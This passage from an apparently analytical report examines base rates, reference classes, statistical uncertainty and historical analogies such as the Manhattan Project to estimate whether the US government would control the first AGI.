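The interval also doesn't account for disputes over how to code cases such as the airplane and the human genome, or for secret inventions that may be missing from the list. Nor does it reflect whether AGI resembles the technologies on the list. Adding thousands of unrelated technologies could make the interval very narrow, but the rate would still be useless for estimating whether the US government would control the first AGI.

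The rates for the IAPS study's individual classes are even less certain, because each class has fewer cases. If the count for megaprojects is seven out of nine, the same method gives an interval of 45% to 94%. For past AI systems, three out of 13 gives 8% to 50%. These intervals barely overlap, so the difference between the two classes is probably real. But for general-purpose technologies, two out of five gives 12% to 77%, which includes the rates for ambitious goals and dual-use technologies. The differences between those three classes could easily be due to chance.

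### Missing and uneven entries

The innovations come from existing lists, not from a random sample of all important technologies. Most of the people who compiled those lists had other purposes, such as explaining economic growth or reviewing research policy, so deliberate cherry-picking is unlikely. Lipsey and his coauthors, for example, had no reason to care who would control AGI. But the lists can still favor one kind of developer by accident.

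The Pivotal author admits that some obvious technologies are missing from Anderson-Samways's data, including CRISPR, among the most important breakthroughs in modern biology, and the F-35 stealth fighter, which nine countries developed together. The author says Anderson-Samways had good reasons for these gaps, related to how he collected the data.

The US government did not control the invention of CRISPR, so adding this omitted case as a 0 would lower the rate from 28% to 27%. The F-35, also omitted, would probably get a 1 because the United States led the program, and adding it alone would raise the rate to 30.6%. Adding both would give a rate of 29.5%.

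The F-35 has a larger effect because most of the inventions on the list are private. At a rate of 28%, between two and three missing private inventions would cancel out one missing government invention. A reviewer looking for gaps should therefore take particular care over military programs.

The entries also vary greatly in breadth. The critic who objected to the codes for the airplane and the genome pointed out that "Nanotechnology," an entire field, counts the same as a single experiment on which hosts a virus can infect. The Standard Model is on the list, but relativity and quantum mechanics are not. The author replied that many important innovations were missing mainly for lack of time.

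Uneven breadth gives extra weight to any field that a compiler has divided finely. The effect on the rate depends on the field. Biology has several narrow entries, including the synthetic poliovirus (1), the synthetic bacterial genome (0) and the human genome (0). Merging those three into one entry with a code of 0.33 would lower the rate only from 28% to 27.6%, because the government's share of them is close to its share of the whole list. But replacing one entry for the atomic bomb with three, for the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the nuclear-armed submarine, all with a code of 1, would raise the rate to 33%.

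Some entries are hardly technologies. The Standard Model is a scientific theory, and no government could decide whether to deploy it. Mass production, one of the five general-purpose technologies in the IAPS study, is a way of organizing factories, so officials have no finished product to acquire. Entries like these get a 0 almost automatically, so they lower the rate but are weak evidence about a system that a government could own. Without mass production, the government-led share of general-purpose technologies would rise from 40% to 50%, or two out of four.

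Excluding international projects, such as the Human Genome Project, creates a different problem. Anderson-Samways and Delaney would still count an AI system as American if some of its money came from other countries, so an AGI project with foreign partners could count even though similar past projects are excluded. If the dual-use class has seven members, adding the Human Genome Project would change its rate from 57% to 63% if the project were coded as government-led, or to 50% if it were not.

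### Importance in hindsight

Every list depends on someone's judgment, usually years later, about which technologies turned out to be important. The definition of a general-purpose technology requires this hindsight, because a technology qualifies only if it eventually becomes widely used. Wide use usually requires many people to be free to make and sell it, so a technology that a government keeps to itself is less likely to qualify. But an AGI that stayed inside one government building could still be among the most important inventions in history. The class therefore leans toward private control, and its rate of government control is probably too low as a guide to AGI.

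Hindsight may bias the count the other way for ambitious goals. Davidson's list includes only technologies that a field was explicitly trying to build. Government projects tend to leave clear evidence of this, such as speeches, budgets and official histories. A company may pursue an equally ambitious goal quietly, or reach it through a series of products without announcing it. Such cases are easier to miss, which would make the 63% too high. Davidson warned that choosing reference classes for AGI is highly subjective.

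The citation rule for past AI systems is biased against secret work, because researchers can cite only what they know about. A classified system will rarely collect 1,000 citations, however capable it is, which pushes the 23% down. The rule also excludes some systems that companies kept secret, which pushes the rate up, so the net effect of secrecy depends on whether governments or companies hid more important work. The number of AI papers has also grown enormously, which makes 1,000 citations easier to reach for a recent model than for one from the 1960s. This lowers the rate by favoring the period when companies led the field. That may be acceptable here, since recent AI projects are probably a better guide to the next one than those of the 1960s.

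### The megaproject list

The highest rate, 78%, comes from the list most likely to overrepresent government projects. Potter's database records the costs of infrastructure such as bridges and airports, along with aircraft and spacecraft. Governments pay for most public works whether or not they involve new technology, and building a highway is a poor comparison for developing an AGI. Few bridges are expensive enough to pass the 0.1% test, but the largest public works could pass it. If two of the nine megaprojects were government public works, removing them would lower the rate from 78% to 71% (5 / 7).

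Uneven cost data also make the government-led share look higher than it was. Auditors publish detailed figures for military aircraft and space programs, and many of the database's figures come from these audits. Private companies rarely have to disclose what they spent developing a single product, so an expensive private project can be missing from the database because nobody outside the company knows the total.

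The threshold has a similar effect. Very few companies in the past could spend 0.1% of GDP on one project, so a list of projects above that line was bound to contain mostly government ones. The list reflects who could afford such projects, but it is not evidence that officials prefer to run expensive projects themselves. The 78% is a good guide to the first AGI only if AGI is also too expensive for private companies to build.

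## Adjusting the rate for war, cost and period

The 28% gives every invention on the Pivotal list the same weight, whether it came from a government at war or a small workshop in peacetime. The US government may have controlled inventions more often under some conditions than others, so the rate that best fits AGI may depend on the conditions under which it arrives. The Pivotal analysis therefore sorts the list by war, cost and date, and separately looks at how the American share of the world's research spending has changed.

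### War and cold war

The author counted the two world wars and the Cold War as wartime, and left out smaller wars because they threatened the country less. Defense spending supports that choice. It peaked at 14.1% of GDP in the First World War, 37.5% in the Second, and 13.2% in the Korean War, which the author used as a stand-in for the Cold War. Spending stayed below 5% during the Gulf, Iraq and Afghanistan wars.

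The US government controlled 5.37 of the 15.5 wartime innovations (35%) and 2.33 of the 12 peacetime ones (19%), so control was about 1.8 times as common in wartime. Other parties still controlled about two-thirds of the wartime innovations, including the laser.

Applying these rates to AGI requires a guess about when it will arrive and whether the country will be at peace. For the timing, the author used a 2024 forecast from Metaculus that gave a 56% chance of AGI within ten years. The author then imagined a US-China cold war that lasts for those ten years, after which 70% of years are peaceful:

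1. If AGI arrives within ten years, the rate is the wartime 35%.
2. If it arrives later, the rate is 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35% = 23.8%.
3. The overall rate is 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 23.8% = 30.1%.

In the peaceful scenario, the first ten years are all peaceful, as are 80% of later years. The rate for later years is then 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 35% = 22.2%, and the overall rate is 0.56 × 19% + 0.44 × 22.2% = 20.4%.

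Expecting AGI sooner widens the gap between the scenarios because it puts more weight on the next ten years. Raising that weight from 56% to 90% gives 33.9% for the cold war scenario and 19.3% for the peace scenario.

A decade of cold war raises the rate only from 28% to 30% because 15.5 of the 27.5 cases, or 56%, come from wartime, so the 28% already reflects a good deal of war. Certainty about a cold war could raise the rate by at most seven points, to 35%, while certainty about peace would lower it by nine. Treating 28% as a peacetime figure and raising it for tension with China would count the wars twice.

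It is also unclear what would count as a cold war with China. If large military budgets are what set the Cold War apart, a rivalry that left defense spending near its peacetime level would look more like peace, even if officials in both countries talked constantly about a race.

### Expensive projects

To compare costs across more than a century, the author converted each project's cost into a share of GDP at the time, then calculated what that share would be worth today. Without this adjustment, almost every early invention would look cheap, because the US economy in 1886 was only about 2% as large as in 2020.

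The government controlled three of the eight projects that would cost more than $1 billion today (38%), compared with 4.7 of the 19.5 cheaper ones (24%). Most of the cheaper projects cost no more than the low hundreds of millions, so lowering the threshold a little would not reclassify them. The exception is the ARPANET, at about $675 million. If it is coded as 1 (government-controlled), moving it into the expensive group would change the rates to 44% (4 / 9) and 20% (3.7 / 18.5), widening the gap from 13 points to 24.

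The author thought AGI was more likely to resemble the expensive projects. The hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2023, cost an estimated $780 million, and the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The author therefore suggested counting each expensive case three times:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 = 31%

The factor of three was a guess, and the author warned against reading it as a claim that AGI is three times as likely to be expensive as cheap. Tripling the weight of the expensive cases gives them 24 / 43.5, or 55%, of the total. This is equivalent to putting the chance of an expensive AGI at 55% and averaging the two rates accordingly. That chance now looks too low. A forecaster who puts it at 95% gets 0.95 × 37.5% + 0.05 × 24.1%, or about 37%. The adjustment can't raise the rate above 37.5%, the rate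 for the expensive cases, however expensive AGI turns out to be.

### Chance could explain both gaps

With so few cases, we would expect some difference between any two groups, even if war and cost had no effect at all. The standard error measures how much the gap between two rates would typically vary by chance. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, it is:

Standard error = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂)

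For war and peace:

1. The wartime term is 0.346 × 0.654 / 15.5 = 0.0146.
2. The peacetime term is 0.194 × 0.806 / 12 = 0.0130.
3. The standard error is √(0.0146 + 0.0130) = 0.166, or 16.6 percentage points.
4. The gap is 34.6% − 19.4% = 15.2 points, which is 0.92 standard errors.

The same steps for cost give an even weaker result.

| Comparison | Rates | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
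|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime and peacetime | 34.6%, 19.4% | 15.2 points | 16.6 points | 0.92 |
| Expensive and cheaper | 37.5%, 24.1% | 13.4 points | 19.7 points | 0.68 |

Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and neither the war gap nor the cost gap reaches one. If war made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 36% of the time. For cost, the figure is about 50%. A 95% interval for the effect of war runs from 17 points less government control to 48 points more.

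A longer list would help only if it were much longer. If the rates and each group's share of the list stayed the same, the war gap would reach 1.96 standard errors at about 126 cases and the cost gap at about 228. It is hard to think of 126 inventions worth comparing with AGI.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, as with the interval around the 28%, because the cases are not independent. The formula also assumes that each case has a code of 0 or 1, but some codes are fractions.

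Apart from the counts, there is still good reason to expect war to make government control more likely, since governments at war have more money, wider legal powers and an urgent use for new weapons. The author also pointed out that many of the government-controlled wartime innovations had an explicit connection to war. A sensible compromise is to move part of the way from 28% toward each group's rate, because moving the full distance would treat a noisy difference as exact. Moving halfway, which is a judgment call, gives about 31% for wartime and 24% for peacetime.

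### The same cases drive both gaps

The atomic bomb is in both the wartime group and the expensive group. Without it, the wartime rate falls from 35% to 30% (4.37 / 14.5), and the rate for expensive projects falls from 38% to 29% (2 / 7). The gap between wartime and peacetime projects shrinks from 15 points to 11, and the gap between expensive projects and others shrinks from 13 points to less than five. Much of the apparent effect of cost therefore comes from one project that was expensive because of a war.

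The peacetime rate is just as sensitive to a single case. The synthetic poliovirus of 2002 accounts for 1 of the 2.33 government-controlled innovations, and removing it would lower the rate from 19% to 12% (1.33 / 11).

Because wars cause expensive projects, a cost gap can appear even when cost has no effect of its own. Suppose the government controls 40% of wartime inventions and 20% of peacetime ones, whatever they cost, and most of the expensive projects happen in wartime:

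| | Wartime cases | Peacetime cases | Government-controlled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 10 | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 33% |
| Cheaper | 5 | 20 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 24% |

The Pivotal author explains the cost gap partly by the fact that much of the most expensive research happens during wars or geopolitical conflicts. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that high cost attracts government control.

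Applying the adjustments one after the other would therefore be a mistake. Starting at 19% and multiplying by 1.8 for a cold war and by 1.6 for cost gives 55%, well above the rate for any group in the study. A proper estimate would use only the projects that were both expensive and wartime, but there are at most eight, so an interval around their rate would cover most of the range from 0 to 100%.

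War is also hard to separate from the date. As the author acknowledged, the wartime group is nearly everything invented between 1914 and 1991, and the peacetime group is everything before and after. Anything else that set those decades apart, such as the growth of federal laboratories, could have produced the gap between the groups. The peacetime group is also a strange mixture, combining the automobile of 1886 with genetic engineering from the 2000s.

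### No clear decline over time

People who doubt that the government could control AGI often argue that the era of large government projects is over. The Pivotal study quotes Leung, who argued in 2019 that control of strategic technologies had shifted from the state to large technology companies. One workshop participant in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* similarly thought there had been relatively few government-led technology projects since the Cold War.

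The Pivotal author looked for this decline by ordering the innovations by date, grouping them in threes and charting the share the government controlled in each group. The chart showed a peak around 1945 but no obvious downward trend.

A chart like that would show only very large declines. With three cases in a group, a single invention changes the share by 33 percentage points. Comparing the earlier half of the list with the later half would work better, but even then a real fall from 40% to 20% would be only about 1.2 standard errors. The chart therefore gives reason to reject a total collapse in government control, but the rate could have halved without showing clearly in the data.

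### The American share of the world's research

The author also looked at research spending, for which there are far more data. If the United States does a smaller share of the world's research, the US government is likely to control a smaller share of the world's inventions, even if it controls the same share of American ones as before.

The Congressional Research Service's *Global Research and Development Expenditures* (2022) reports that the American share of the world's research and development (R&D) funding fell steeply, from 69% in 1960 to 31% in 2020, but the Pivotal author concluded that the 69% was a misreading. The author traced it to a diagram in a 1997 Commerce Department report that gave the American share of R&D funding within the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and so left out the Soviet Union and every other country outside the group. If the G7 did 80% of the world's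 research in 1960, for example, 69% of the G7 total would be only 55% of the world total.

Some evidence is consistent with a US share of 69% of world R&D in 1960. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American science policy, the same Commerce Department report stated that the United States did 70% of the world's R&D in 1950. A companion report, *International Plans, Policies, and Investments in Science and Technology* (1997), says the country did more than twice as much R&D as the rest of the world that year. But a figure of 69% for 1960 would mean that the American share hardly changed in a decade when Europe and Japan were rebuilding and the Soviet Union was expanding its research, so a misreading is still the more likely explanation.

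The author's own estimate compares the United States with six other large economies. The American share was 52% in 1961, when the group included the Soviet Union, and 39% in 2020, when China had replaced it. The author thought the underlying decline might be only five to ten percentage points, because the figures fluctuate and some years are missing. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 data give 40% for the same seven countries, so the author's 2020 figure seems sound.

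China accounts for most of the recent change. Between 2000 and 2020 its share of world R&D rose from 4.9% to 24.8%, while the American share fell from 39.9% to 30.7%. The American share of the G7's R&D rose, however. It was 48% in 1990 and 52% in 2000, according to the National Science Foundation's *International R&D Comparisons*, and 58% in 2020, as calculated from Congressional Research Service data. SSTI's *Ten institutions captured one-fifth of federal higher-ed S&E obligations in 2024* notes more recent news coverage reporting that China has overtaken the United States in total R&D spending.

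The study did not convert the decline into an adjustment. As a rough upper limit, multiplying the 28% by 39/52 would lower it to 21%. That adjustment is too large because many of the inventions behind the 28% date from years when the American share had already fallen. Total R&D is also a poor guide to AI in particular because, as the author noted, it includes the development of new skincare products and ice cream flavors. A direct estimate of the chance that the United States builds AGI first would be better than an adjustment based on total R&D.

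### The federal share of American research

The Pivotal paper suggests, but does not investigate, measuring the government's share of research *within* the United States. This share bears more directly on control, since whoever pays for a project can usually stop it.

The federal share of US R&D funding has fallen much further than the American share of world research. The National Academies put the federal share at 65% in 1960 and 43% in 1992. According to *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022*, from the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the federal government funded $164 billion of that year's R&D, or 18%, and businesses funded $673 billion, or 75%.

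Total R&D spending has kept growing, to $937 billion in 2023 and an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Businesses still paid for 75% in 2024, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies. The federal government, states, universities and nonprofits together paid for the other 25%. The federal share will probably fall further, since NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* found that most agencies expected to commit less money to R&D the following year.

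The government remains more important in basic research, which seeks new knowledge rather than a particular product. It funded 60% to 70% of this work from 1960 to the early 1990s and 40.6% in 2024, when it was still the largest funder. If AGI depends on a new scientific idea, federal money may well have helped produce that idea. If AGI comes mainly from building larger versions of existing systems, that work is closer to development, which companies mostly fund.

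The government can fund a technology without controlling it, as it did with the integrated circuit. Even when it paid for most American R&D, companies, universities and nonprofits carried out 80% to 90% of the work. But the government influenced their work largely through contracts and grants, and it now pays for a much smaller share of it.

Changes in federal research funding may also explain the gap between the wartime and peacetime rates. The federal government funded little research before the Second World War, more than half of US research during most of the Cold War, and less than a fifth now. The wartime rate of 35% therefore comes largely from decades when the government was the country's main research funder. Stanford (2026) concluded in a review of emerging technologies that it no longer is. A new cold war might not restore the old rate unless the federal share of research funding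 also recovered.

There is no good way to turn the 18% into a precise correction. If government control had fallen in proportion to federal funding, it would have dropped by more than 70% since 1960, and the Pivotal list shows no sign of so large a drop. The government may have kept paying for an unusually large share of the most important projects while businesses paid for more of the routine ones. Still, among the evidence on changes over time, the federal share is the best reason to set the rate for a new American invention somewhat below the historical average.

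### Whether high cost still points to the government

The Pivotal author wrote that spending around 0.3% of GDP, the level of the Manhattan Project, would be unprecedented outside war and cold war. Some of the largest recent scientific and military projects cost far less. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and several countries shared that cost. The F-35 fighter program should cost the United States about $16 billion a year, or 0.06% of GDP.

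Technology companies have now passed that level in peacetime. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) collects the companies' October forecasts of their capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and computers). The percentages below assume a US GDP of about $32 trillion.

| Company | Capital spending in 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
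| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.4–0.5% |
| All four | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

Together, the four companies are spending seven to eight times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took in an average year from 1943 to 1945, and each company alone is spending a larger share than the project did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts total spending by five technology companies at up to $828 billion, or about 2.6% of GDP.

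These sums cover far more than one AGI project. They pay for Amazon's warehouses, cloud computing that the companies rent to other businesses, and the computers that run existing AI products. Some of the money goes to data centers abroad. But capital spending excludes AI researchers' salaries, and some leading AI developers rent their computers from these companies, so these sums do not measure any one developer's budget.

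At 0.3% of GDP, a modern Manhattan Project would cost about $96 billion a year. The four companies could pay for it by redirecting 13% of what they are spending.

This weakens the argument that the rate should be higher because AGI will be expensive, especially if the increase is based on the IAPS study's megaprojects. That study's threshold of 0.1% of GDP is now about $32 billion a year, and Meta, the smallest spender of the four, is at more than four times that. The 78% rate for those projects comes from a time when hardly any company could afford one. Large companies could always afford the Pivotal study's threshold of $1 billion, and the government controlled only three of the eight projects above it (38%). That rate is therefore less out of date than the 78%, though it was never strong evidence.

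High cost may now even make a government project less likely. Amazon's capital spending in 2026 is larger than all the R&D that the federal government funded in 2022. Anderson-Samways and Delaney write that Congress may be reluctant to approve the sums needed to compete with the leading companies, but that the government could become willing to outspend them after a major national security shock. One of their participants added that a consortium might need little public money, because the government could coordinate laboratories that already had funding.

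The government could outspend the companies in a serious conflict. If defense spending returned to its Korean War peak of 13.2% of GDP, it would come to about $4.2 trillion a year, nearly six times the four companies' combined capital spending. In peacetime, an expensive AGI now favors the companies already paying for the data centers, but in a war on the scale of those in the Pivotal study, the government would again have the most money.

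The companies' advantage also depends on investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the AI race was reducing the companies' cash flow, and that fears about the spending had helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. If the cost of AGI rose beyond what shareholders and lenders would accept, the AI companies might have to ask the government for money, and officials could demand a share of control in return.

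## Turning several rates into one probability

The starting points range from 23% for past AI systems to 78% for megaprojects, and the Pivotal study's is 28%. A forecaster has to choose one or combine them.

### The reference class problem

AGI would be a general-purpose technology, an ambitious engineering goal, a dual-use technology, an AI system and probably a megaproject. Each of these classes has a different base rate, and the counts alone aren't enough to choose between them. This is the reference class problem, which Cheng (2009) argued comes up in court every day because statistical inferences depend on how someone classifies people and events.

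In one of the cases Cheng discussed, a federal court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven earlier trips. The court used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but toll collectors seem an absurd reference class for this estimate.

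Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this problem affects the frequency interpretation of probability and, in some version, the other main interpretations as well. These include the subjectivist one, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls 35% a personal belief must still decide whether megaprojects or past AI systems should guide that belief.

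*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million policies, for example, can check which way of classifying drivers best predicts accidents. Forecasters can't do the same here because there will be only one first AGI.

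Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied to Cheng that the right reference class contains the cases that share all the relevant features of the new case. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome. At an intersection, for example, a green light correlates with safety and the color of the car ahead does not, so a driver should watch the light. A feature that only repeats information from another can be left out.

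*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* cites Franklin for its definition of relevance, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney accepted features that were "hypothetically" correlated with government leadership. They justified each feature with an argument and estimated its effect only after choosing it. Franklin allows prior knowledge of this kind if someone, such as a committee of experts, scrutinizes it.

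The counts do allow a rough test of whether being an AI system matters. If each IAPS class is as small as its rate allows, and none of the 13 AI systems is also in another class, then between 11 and 18 of the other 22 innovations were government-led, depending on how the classes overlap. That is a rate of 50% to 82%, compared with 23% for the AI systems. Even the smallest gap is 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence that being an AI system matters is stronger than the Pivotal study's evidence that war or cost does.

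Franklin's rule is then hard to apply, because no past technology shares all five features with AGI. No past AI system has even been a megaproject. GPT-4's hardware cost about 3% of the 2023 threshold for a megaproject.

For cases like this, Franklin borrows the example of Jones, a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose 99% of Texans are millionaires, only 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has counted Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem of combining the two figures "unsolved." If the classes give similar rates, the choice between them hardly matters. If the rates conflict, any combination is unreliable, and people may have to argue on other grounds about which feature matters more. The rates for AGI, 23% and 78%, conflict in much the same way.

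### Averages and weights

The simplest combination is a plain average of the five IAPS rates:

(40% + 63% + 57% + 78% + 23%) / 5 = 52%

A simple average gives each of the five classes equal weight, which is as much a judgment as any other choice of weights. Leaving out megaprojects, on the grounds that companies can now afford them, lowers the average to 46%.

The case for giving past AI systems more weight is that they are the only class made up of the same kind of technology, and many of them came from the companies now trying to build AGI. The other four classes average 59.5%. If past AI systems get a weight of *w* and the other four share the rest equally, the combined rate is:

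(*w* × 23%) + ((1 − *w*) × 59.5%)

| Weight on past AI systems | Combined rate |
|---|---|
| 20% (plain average) | 52% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 100% | 23% |

Each additional ten points of weight lowers the result by a little under four points. No set of weights can bring it below 23%, the lowest of the rates. Anyone who forecasts less than that must be relying on something besides these classes or doubting the 23% itself. Doubt would be reasonable, since the rate comes from so few systems.

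By contrast, eight of the 11 IAPS workshop participants raised their forecasts because of the class data. Some named the classes that had influenced them, citing megaprojects three times, dual-use technologies twice and ambitious goals once. Megaprojects have the highest rate, but recent company spending has undermined that rate more than any other.

### What the regression does

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also gave the participants an interactive tool that combines the classes by linear regression. Users weight each class by how relevant they think it is to AIR-10. With every weight set to 1, the tool gives a 59% probability of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

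A linear regression starts from a baseline and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each feature a technology has:

Predicted rate = baseline + effect of feature 1 + effect of feature 2 + …

The software finds the baseline and effects that best fit the past cases. It uses flat priors, so it treats effects of every size as equally plausible before taking the cases into account.

A hypothetical set of 40 past technologies, ten of each kind, shows why this can differ from an average. The table gives the number that the government led.

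| | Not dual-use | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **Expensive** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The government led 12 of the 20 expensive technologies (60%) and 11 of the 20 dual-use ones (55%). These rates average 57.5%. The regression has a baseline of 20% and adds 30 percentage points if a technology is expensive and 20 if it is dual-use, so it predicts 70% for a new technology with both features.

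In this example the regression gives the right answer, since the government led seven of the ten technologies with both features. The average is too low because half of the expensive technologies were not dual-use, and half of the dual-use ones were cheap. Averaging treats the new technology as a typical member of each class, but the new technology has more of the relevant features than a typical member. A feature can also make the government less likely to lead, as being an AI system probably does, and the regression then lowers the probability.

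Another advantage of the regression is that it can count each innovation once, whereas an average of class rates counts the atomic bomb once for every class it belongs to.

But adding up the effects assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. That could be wrong if, for example, high cost attracts the government only when a technology also has military uses. The interval is 67 points wide because the regression estimates a baseline and five effects from only 35 innovations, then applies them to a combination of features that none of the 35 had. The interval includes the plain average of 52%, the Pivotal study's 28% and even the 23% for past AI systems, so the seven-point difference between the average and the regression estimate isn't very meaningful.

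### The Manhattan Project analogy

Some people prefer to use the single closest case rather than weight several. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2."

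The case for the comparison depends on there being something to guard. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that a startup could not protect superintelligence from determined foreign spies, and that developing it privately would amount to handing it to the Chinese Communist Party. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

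People on the other side compare AGI to electricity. Tanks and missiles depend on electricity, yet no government ever gathered its country's electrical engineers at a secret site. For most military technology, private firms openly make the steel, power and engines, and the government keeps the last few steps secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of the supply chain. If AGI is a general input that many firms make, agencies can buy it and combine it with their own secret data and software without controlling the firms.

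On the question of theft, the bomb is a better comparison for AGI than electricity. The electricity argument was stronger in 2024, when AI models needed a lot of extra software to do much useful work. An AGI could write that software itself, so a foreign government that stole a copy would have most of what it needed, whereas a stolen power station would not help it design a bomber. The huge clusters of specialized chips that developers use for training may also be a bottleneck comparable to uranium enrichment.

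The government would not necessarily have to run the project. Officials could instead set security rules for the labs, write conditions into contracts and restrict chip exports, none of which would satisfy the build-and-acquire rule. If several companies are close to AGI, protecting one lab would leave the others' secrets exposed, which may be why Aschenbrenner expected a merger.

The bomb also came with better warning. In 1941 a British committee could tell officials roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how long it would take to build. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AGI, and developers may not know that a training run will produce AGI until it does. Officials might recognize AGI only after a company has built it, too late to control its development.

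Some critics of the Manhattan Project comparison do not expect private control. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program as a model because it drew on the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project was narrowly focused. The government also led Apollo, so using it as the model changes how an AGI project might look but does not make government control less likely.

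The Federation of American Scientists raises a different objection, that calling publicly for a new Manhattan Project is contradictory because secrecy affected everything about the original. Supporters of the original lobbied in private, as Einstein and Szilard did with their letter to Roosevelt. If people now use the name for any large government investment, their calls for a "Manhattan Project" are weak evidence that the government would take control. The objection also slightly supports the case for government control, since a real successor might leave few public traces, at least until it began hiring most of the leading researchers.

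In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang writes about the Genesis Mission, a federal AI campaign, and argues that Washington does not own the source of innovation and is waiting in line like a customer. The same distinction between buying and controlling is why this report does not count the integrated circuit as government-controlled. Gibbons similarly points out that the president alone can order a nuclear launch, while the heads of AI companies decide whether to release a powerful model.

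Both describe the present accurately enough, but Aschenbrenner would agree with the description. He expected the government to step in partly because he thought it intolerable for chief executives to hold such power. Private control today can therefore support either prediction, and the disagreement is about whether officials will tolerate it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. It concludes that historical analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. That seems right, because a single case can teach a useful lesson about guarding secrets, but it is a much poorer basis for a probability.

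Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for very small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. The atomic bomb is one success in one case, so the rule gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 67%. Electricity, which the US government did not control, gives (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 33%. A single precedent is too little evidence to support an estimate outside that range, so a higher or lower one has to rely on arguments about how AGI would work, such as the one about theft.

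### Updating with odds

Once a forecaster has a starting probability, Bayes' rule gives a way to adjust it for new evidence. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the government will control the first AGI than if it will not. A ratio below 1 lowers the estimate.

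Some recent forecasts of government control are as low as 11%. To get there from the Pivotal study's 28%:

1. The old odds are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.389.
2. The new odds are 0.11 / 0.89 = 0.124.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.124 / 0.389 = 0.32, or about one third.

The same steps work for the other starting points.

| Starting probability | Starting odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 11% |
|---|---|---|
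| 23% (past AI systems) | 0.30 | 0.41, about two fifths |
| 28% (Pivotal study) | 0.39 | 0.32, about one third |
| 52% (plain average) | 1.08 | 0.11, about one ninth |
| 59% (regression) | 1.44 | 0.086, about one twelfth |

Suppose the government controls the first AGI in 28 of 100 possible futures. If a piece of evidence appears in 30% of those 28 futures and 90% of the other 72, the ratio is one third. Seeing that evidence leaves 8.4 futures with government control and 64.8 without it, so the probability of government control falls from 28% to 8.4 / 73.2, or about 11%.

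The starting points are not quite comparable, because only the IAPS rates assume that the first AGI is American. If the 11% covers AGI built anywhere, and the first AGI has a 90% chance of being American, the 59% should be lowered to 0.9 × 59% = 53%. The ratio needed is then about one ninth.

### Evidence that strong

The most obvious possible reason to lower the probability is that the government has no AGI project, but how much this matters depends on how close AGI is. The US had no atomic bomb project in 1935, ten years before it built the bomb, so if AGI is ten years away, the lack of a project now means little.

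Suppose instead that AGI is two years away and the government has not started a project. The Army took command of the bomb project almost three years before the first test, signed the ENIAC contract more than two years before the machine was ready, and ARPA began funding its network about three years before it worked. The government had committed itself more than two years before the end in all three cases. By the rule of succession, the chance of a later start is (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%. If a private company will build AGI first, and the chance of seeing no government project two years beforehand is then 95%, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. That would lower an estimate of 28% to 8%, and one of 59% to 23%.

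Three famous projects are weak evidence for this estimate, and a late start is easier now than it was then. The government had to build the bomb project almost from nothing, but it could take over an AI project by signing a contract with a company that already has the staff and computers. If the chance of a late start is 50%, the ratio is only about one half, which lowers 28% to 17% and 59% to 43%.

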